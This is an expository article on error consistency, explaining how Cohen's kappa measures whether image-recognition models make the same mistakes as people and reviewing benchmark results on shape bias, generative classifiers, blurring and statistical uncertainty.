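A model and a person with the same accuracy may still misidentify different pictures. When the best models caught up with people on altered pictures in 2021, the pictures they got wrong were mostly not the ones people got wrong. Models' mistakes have since become more like people's, but people's mistakes still resemble one another more than any model's mistakes resemble them. It is less clear how much this matters, partly because a model that makes hardly any mistakes can't share many with people.

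### Error consistency

To compare two observers' mistakes, researchers show both the same images and count how often they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Raw agreement is not very informative, because two accurate observers agree on most images even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), by Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, therefore introduced error consistency, which applies an older statistic, Cohen's kappa, to the right and wrong answers:

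κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two independent observers with accuracies *a* and *b* are both right on a share *ab* of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and *p*ₑ is the sum of these shares. Kappa is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

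Suppose two observers each name 95% of 1,000 images correctly. By chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. If they agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. Each observer has then missed 50 images, and 15 of these are the same for both, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Most of each observer's mistakes are therefore not shared, even though the two agree on 93% of the images.

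*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. If two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the probability that one copies the other's result, right or wrong, rather than answering independently. In the example, one observer would copy the other on 26% of the images.

A difference in accuracy limits how high kappa can go. If a person is right on 75% of the images and a model is right on 95%, they can agree on at most 80% of the images, which happens when the person misses every image that the model misses. Chance agreement is 72.5%, so kappa is at most 0.27. A model that makes no mistakes gets a kappa of 0, whichever images the person misses.

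### Results in 2021

The model-vs-human benchmark calculates kappa between a model and each person at every distortion strength, then averages over people, strengths and the 17 sets of images. Geirhos and colleagues show the value for people compared with each other only as a point in a chart. Wolff and colleagues give it as 0.43, and Chang Ortega and colleagues as about 0.39. The models of 2021 compare as follows:

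| | OOD accuracy | Raw agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People with each other** | **72%** | – | **0.43** |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M, highest kappa of six | 67.2% | 73.3% | 0.252 |
| SWSL, larger network | 69.8% | 75.2% | 0.237 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 67.7% | 72.7% | 0.211 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L, 14 million images | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.206 |
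| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student shows why the correction for chance matters. It has the highest raw agreement with people of all 52 models, but only because both are usually right. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is higher than that of only seven other models.

The limit that unequal accuracies place on kappa may explain part of Noisy Student's low value. At the overall averages of 83% and 72%, kappa could still reach 0.69, but the benchmark calculates it separately for each distortion strength, and some are easy. Where people score 90% and a model 98%, for example, kappa can't exceed 0.31. Noisy Student's low kappa therefore reflects some mixture of making unusual mistakes and making very few.

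The two ResNet-50 networks are more informative because neither is more accurate than people on average. Training on hashtagged images raised accuracy by 12 points but kappa by only 0.003. The network made far fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were no more human-like than before.

Geirhos and colleagues found that the 17 sets fall into two groups. On the five where people were still more accurate than the best models (sketches, edges, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blur), accuracy predicted kappa almost perfectly, and large training sets raised both. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL agreed more with people than with ordinary networks. On the other twelve sets, where the best models beat people, more accurate models did not have higher kappa.

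They do not fully explain the difference, some of which probably follows from the measure itself. While a model is less accurate than people, each gain brings its accuracy closer to theirs and allows more agreement, but once it has passed them, each further gain allows less. Besides being alike in whether people or models are ahead, the five sets all force the viewer to rely on overall form. A model that learns to use form will therefore improve on them for roughly the reason that people do well.

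A regression on all 52 models, like the one for accuracy, links higher kappa to larger training sets (p = 0.00003) and to transformers (p = 0.02). It accounts for half of the variation in kappa. Training without labels made no significant difference by itself (p = 0.10), but its effect depended on the size of the training set (p = 0.006). The evidence for this interaction is weak. All eight self-supervised networks trained on ImageNet's images, so the interaction must come from how the researchers classified a few unusual models such as CLIP.

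### Why models fail alike

Models agree with each other much more than with people, even when their architectures differ. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data. If a dataset contains shortcuts, such as fur that gives away a dog, any sufficiently flexible network will find them and fail where they fail. They tested two predictions of this idea by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks. These are the kappas:

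| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketch | Stylised | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, limited to tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

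Models with different architectures but the same training images made far more similar errors (0.66 on average) than models with the same architecture but different training images (0.31). The flexible transformer's errors were also closer to ResNet-50's than were those of BagNet-9, which can't combine information from distant parts of a picture. Both predictions therefore hold, though changing the training images hardly mattered on silhouettes, and BagNet-9 was almost as close to ResNet-50 as the transformer was on cue-conflict images.

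The kappa of 0.09 for stylised images exaggerates the effect. The second network had trained on such images and should be much better at them, and a gap in accuracy lowers the highest possible kappa. The result for edges is stronger evidence, because neither network had trained on edge images.

This fits the retraining experiments, in which the kinds of image in the training set mattered more than the method. It also suggests one reason models differ from people. People don't learn to recognise objects from 1.3 million captionless photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, so they have had little reason to pick up the same shortcuts.

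### Shape and texture

The cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another to test for one shortcut, classifying by texture instead of shape. Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either cue. It averages 96% in people, with individuals between 92% and 99%. Most networks trained only on ImageNet score between 20% and 30%.

Large-scale pretraining has narrowed this gap a great deal. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that the version of ViT-22B fine-tuned on 384-pixel images reached 87%, the highest for any vision model at the time.

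Its mistakes changed much less. That version has a kappa of 0.26, slightly below CLIP's in 2021. The version for 560-pixel images has the highest kappa of the three, but its 0.281 on the benchmark's leaderboard only matches CLIP's. It is also the least accurate on the altered pictures.

Shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither cue, a serious weakness that Wolff and colleagues say was pointed out in work by Fenil Doshi and others. Suppose a person sees 100 cue-conflict images and gives 80 shape answers, 4 texture answers and 16 others. Their shape bias is 95%. A model that gives 10 shape answers, no texture answers and 90 senseless ones has a shape bias of 100%.

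Jaini and colleagues found that CLIP's shape bias fell from 80% to 57% when they used 80 phrasings per category instead of one. The same change raised its accuracy on the benchmark by 16 points. The image network was identical in both tests, so the wording alone caused the 23-point drop in shape bias.

A high shape bias also doesn't make a network robust, as the adversarially trained networks of 2021 showed. Kappa was 0.178 for the network without adversarial training and 0.240 for the one with the strongest adversarial training, whose accuracy was about four points lower. That network was the least accurate of the five but had the most human-like errors, with a higher kappa than either SWSL network.

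### Text-to-image models as classifiers

All the models so far are discriminative, which means they learn to match an image to a label or a text. A generative model learns what images look like. Vision scientists have long debated whether the brain recognises things by working out what could have produced the image on the retina, an idea that goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1867. Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers to test whether generative models resemble people more closely than discriminative ones do.

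Two of them, Google's Imagen and the open model Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise from an image with the help of a text description. To classify a picture, the experimenters add noise to it and have the model reconstruct it 16 times, each time with a different prompt, such as "A bad photo of a dog" or "A bad photo of a car". The model's answer is the category whose reconstruction is closest to the original. The experimenters repeat this with different amounts of noise and give more weight to reconstructions from light noise.

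The justification is Bayes' rule. If all 16 categories are equally common, the most probable category for a picture is the one under which the picture itself is most probable, and the reconstruction error approximates that probability. The third generator, Parti, builds images piece by piece and can calculate the probability directly. The diffusion method is far too slow for practical use, since every picture requires reconstructions for each possible answer. These are the results:

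| | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| **People** | **96%** | **72%** | **0.43** |

Imagen comes close to people on shape bias and accuracy, and its kappa was the highest on record in 2023. Stable Diffusion and Parti do no better than CLIP on kappa, so generative training made errors more human-like in at most one of three cases. For shape bias, the fairest comparison is with CLIP using one phrasing, because the generators also used only one. On that comparison, the generators lead by 12 to 19 points rather than 35 to 42.

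Jaini and colleagues suspected that models trained with the noise learn to ignore fine texture. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with similar noise, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%. Adding noise to the test pictures as well raised the bias to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and kappa fell to 0.18, lower than the ordinary network's kappa. Noise can therefore produce a preference for shape without making a network's errors more human-like.

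### Blurring the test pictures

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for Imagen's kappa, which is that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 pixels a side. They did the same to the test pictures of an ordinary discriminative model, OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14, without retraining it:

| OpenCLIP with | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
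| Pictures blurred by 2.5 pixels | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| A filter trained to maximise kappa | 95% | 73% | 0.38 |

OpenCLIP had a higher kappa than Imagen when the pictures were shrunk, so a model does not have to be generative to make human-like errors. Blurring closed 60% of the gap between OpenCLIP and the human value of 0.43. The gains appeared under all the distortions and in almost all the other models, especially those that cut the picture into small patches.

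The researchers tuned both the blur and the trained filter to the benchmark's human answers, which makes a high result more likely. But a filter they built only from the 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity still gave 0.365. Much of the difference between OpenCLIP's errors and people's therefore seems to come from detail that the model receives but people viewing an image briefly do not.

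Shrinking the images can't explain the shape bias of every generator. Stable Diffusion (512 pixels wide) and Parti (256) receive images larger than the originals, yet they have shape biases of 93% and 92%. Generative training may increase shape bias in some other way, or the choice of phrasing may contribute, as it did for CLIP.

### Between the two kinds of training

The generators and CLIP differ in training data, size and architecture as well as in what they learn to do. Chang Ortega and colleagues tried to isolate the last of these. They used a joint energy-based model, a network that can act as a classifier and as a model of images at once. For an image *x*, it outputs a score *f* for each label *y*, as any classifier does. The probability of a label is

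*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*, *y*)) / (sum of exp(*f*(*x*, *y*′)) over all labels *y*′).

Training also treats the sum in the denominator as proportional to the probability of the image, so a natural-looking picture should receive high scores and a random pattern low ones. The joint probability of an image and its label is the probability of the label given the image times the probability of the image, so its logarithm is the sum of a discriminative part and a generative part. A weight α sets the balance between them, from 0 for ordinary classification to 1 for purely generative training.

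The team trained eleven such networks with different values of α and compared them with people on six tests. Kappa was highest at an intermediate α, but still lower than for Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The other five tests covered judgements of how similar two image patches look, judgements of how glossy a surface is, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, shape bias, and which parts of a picture matter for recognition. The best α ranged from 0.3 for the important parts of a picture to 0.8 for uncertainty.

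No extreme value of α won any of the six tests, but this alone is weak evidence. Nine of the eleven values are intermediate, so if α had no effect and the tests were independent, this would happen by chance about 30% of the time. A purely generative network also never learns to assign labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests that require them. The gradual change in results with α is better evidence, as is the steady rise in shape bias to nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. All the networks had the same architecture and training images, so the training objective does seem to matter here.

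### How certain the scores are

Until 2025, researchers usually reported kappa without a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping. A program draws images at random from the original experiment, with some appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculates kappa. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

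The intervals are wide. In a simulation with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 images, and the benchmark has between 160 and 640 images per condition. Averaging over the 17 sets narrows them a lot, but no model's interval in the 2021 ranking is clearly separate from its neighbours'. The overall order of the models is still fairly stable. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones is 0.88, which means about 94% of model pairs stay in the same order.

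The gap between people and models remains under this test, and CLIP is still the best of the 52 models. But a difference as small as the one between ResNet-50's 0.208 and ViT-L's 0.206 means nothing, and even one of 0.02 or 0.03 may well be due to chance. Klein and colleagues found the same problem in Brain-Score, a widely used ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. Any of its ten most human-like models by this measure could have been in second place.

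The intervals seem to account only for uncertainty from the choice of images. Most distortions had only four observers, and another four might give a different value. The published human figures of 0.43 and 0.39 differ by as much as many models do.

For new experiments, they recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%, because above that the result depends on only a few mistakes.

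### Mild and severe distortions

An average over all distortion strengths can also hide differences. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the benchmark's conditions by how hard people found them. They converted each person's accuracy *a* to ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and calculated

difficulty = (average on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation on undistorted pictures).

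For example, if people average 90% accuracy on undistorted pictures, the converted value is 2.2. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 70% reduces the value to 0.85. Dividing that change by a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a difficulty score of about −3.4. A statistical procedure then sorted the conditions into four groups: practically undistorted, mild, severe, and so extreme that people were only guessing.

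Under mild distortion, CNNs and models trained on images and text made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers. Under severe distortion, the CNNs fell behind, and their kappa was close to zero for strong blur and strong noise. Models trained on images and text did well under both mild and severe distortion. People agreed with each other more than with any model.

The ranking combines kappa with a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The two measures can diverge. At low contrast, for example, people largely fail on the same pictures but give different wrong answers. Under some mild distortions, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement, so when a model and a person are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer.

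These patterns can't be attributed to architecture alone. The models trained on images and text also had much larger and more varied training sets. Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet among the transformers, but it is a CNN. Transformers may also score badly under mild distortion partly because they make so few mistakes there, which limits how high kappa can go.

### Are better models becoming less human-like?

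Drew Linsley and colleagues argued in 2025 that progress in AI no longer yields better models of biological vision. For years, more accurate networks also resembled primate vision more closely. They say the resemblance has stopped growing as networks reach or pass human accuracy, and is shrinking on some measures. Athreya and Malladi make a similar claim in the title of their comparison on silhouettes, *More Accurate, Less Human*.

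The results on the 17 sets partly support this. Noisy Student is far more accurate than CLIP and has a much lower kappa, and OpenCLIP's errors became more human-like when blurring made it less accurate. But kappa does not fall steadily as accuracy rises. OpenCLIP, with 78% accuracy and a kappa of 0.28, makes errors that are just as human-like as those of the 2021 CLIP model, which has 71% accuracy.

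Kappa is also a poor measure of whether models make the same mistakes as people, because it has to fall as a model approaches perfect accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and kappa on the benchmark. The highest possible kappa is 0.674, which a model can reach only with an accuracy of 67%. This is higher than the human value because a model can be a compromise between several people. If one person gets everything right and another gets everything wrong, a model that is right half the time agrees with each of them on half the images. At 100% accuracy, the only possible kappa is 0. In 2021, accuracy and kappa rose together on the silhouettes because models were still behind people. Most models are now ahead, so one would expect the relationship to weaken or reverse even if nothing changed in how they recognise objects.

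Klein and colleagues suggest using pictures that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the share of results that the model copies from people, whatever the model's accuracy. But accuracy still limits how high kappa can go. A model that is right on 95% of such pictures makes so few mistakes that it can copy at most a tenth of a person's results.

Wolff and colleagues believe that the trade-off is more than arithmetic, because a machine that beats people must use information that people do not, and this should make its behaviour less human-like. That is plausible for the fine detail in the benchmark's pictures, since blurring them lowered accuracy and raised kappa. But a model could also beat people using the same information, because people's attention sometimes lapses. Its remaining mistakes would then be on pictures that people find hard too.

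### Whether human-like mistakes are desirable

For someone who only wants pictures labelled correctly, a model that makes fewer mistakes is better, whatever those mistakes are. When people and models check each other, it can help if the model's mistakes differ from a person's. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of the pictures. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If their kappa is 0.28, like CLIP's, both are wrong on 3.5%. At the human value of 0.43, this rises to 4.9%. A second person would therefore catch fewer of the first person's mistakes than an equally accurate model would. The different mistakes help only if someone can find out who is right when the person and the model disagree.

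Xu and colleagues argue instead for models that fail as people do, because people can predict and understand them more easily. They also expect such models to get worse gradually as images deteriorate, as people do, rather than excel at one distortion and collapse under another. However, more human-like errors do not always come with more reliable recognition. The adversarially trained networks' errors became more human-like, but their accuracy fell and rotating an image by 90 degrees still disrupted their recognition.

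Human-like errors matter most to scientists who use networks as models of the visual system. For them, a network that names more pictures correctly than people do is an inaccurate model of human vision. A high kappa still would not prove that a network works like the brain, just as blurring the pictures given to OpenCLIP did not change how it processes them.

For safety, the kind of mistake may matter more than whether people share it. A driver-assistance system that mistakes a van for a truck will usually still brake, while one that mistakes it for open sky may not. Kappa counts both only as wrong answers.
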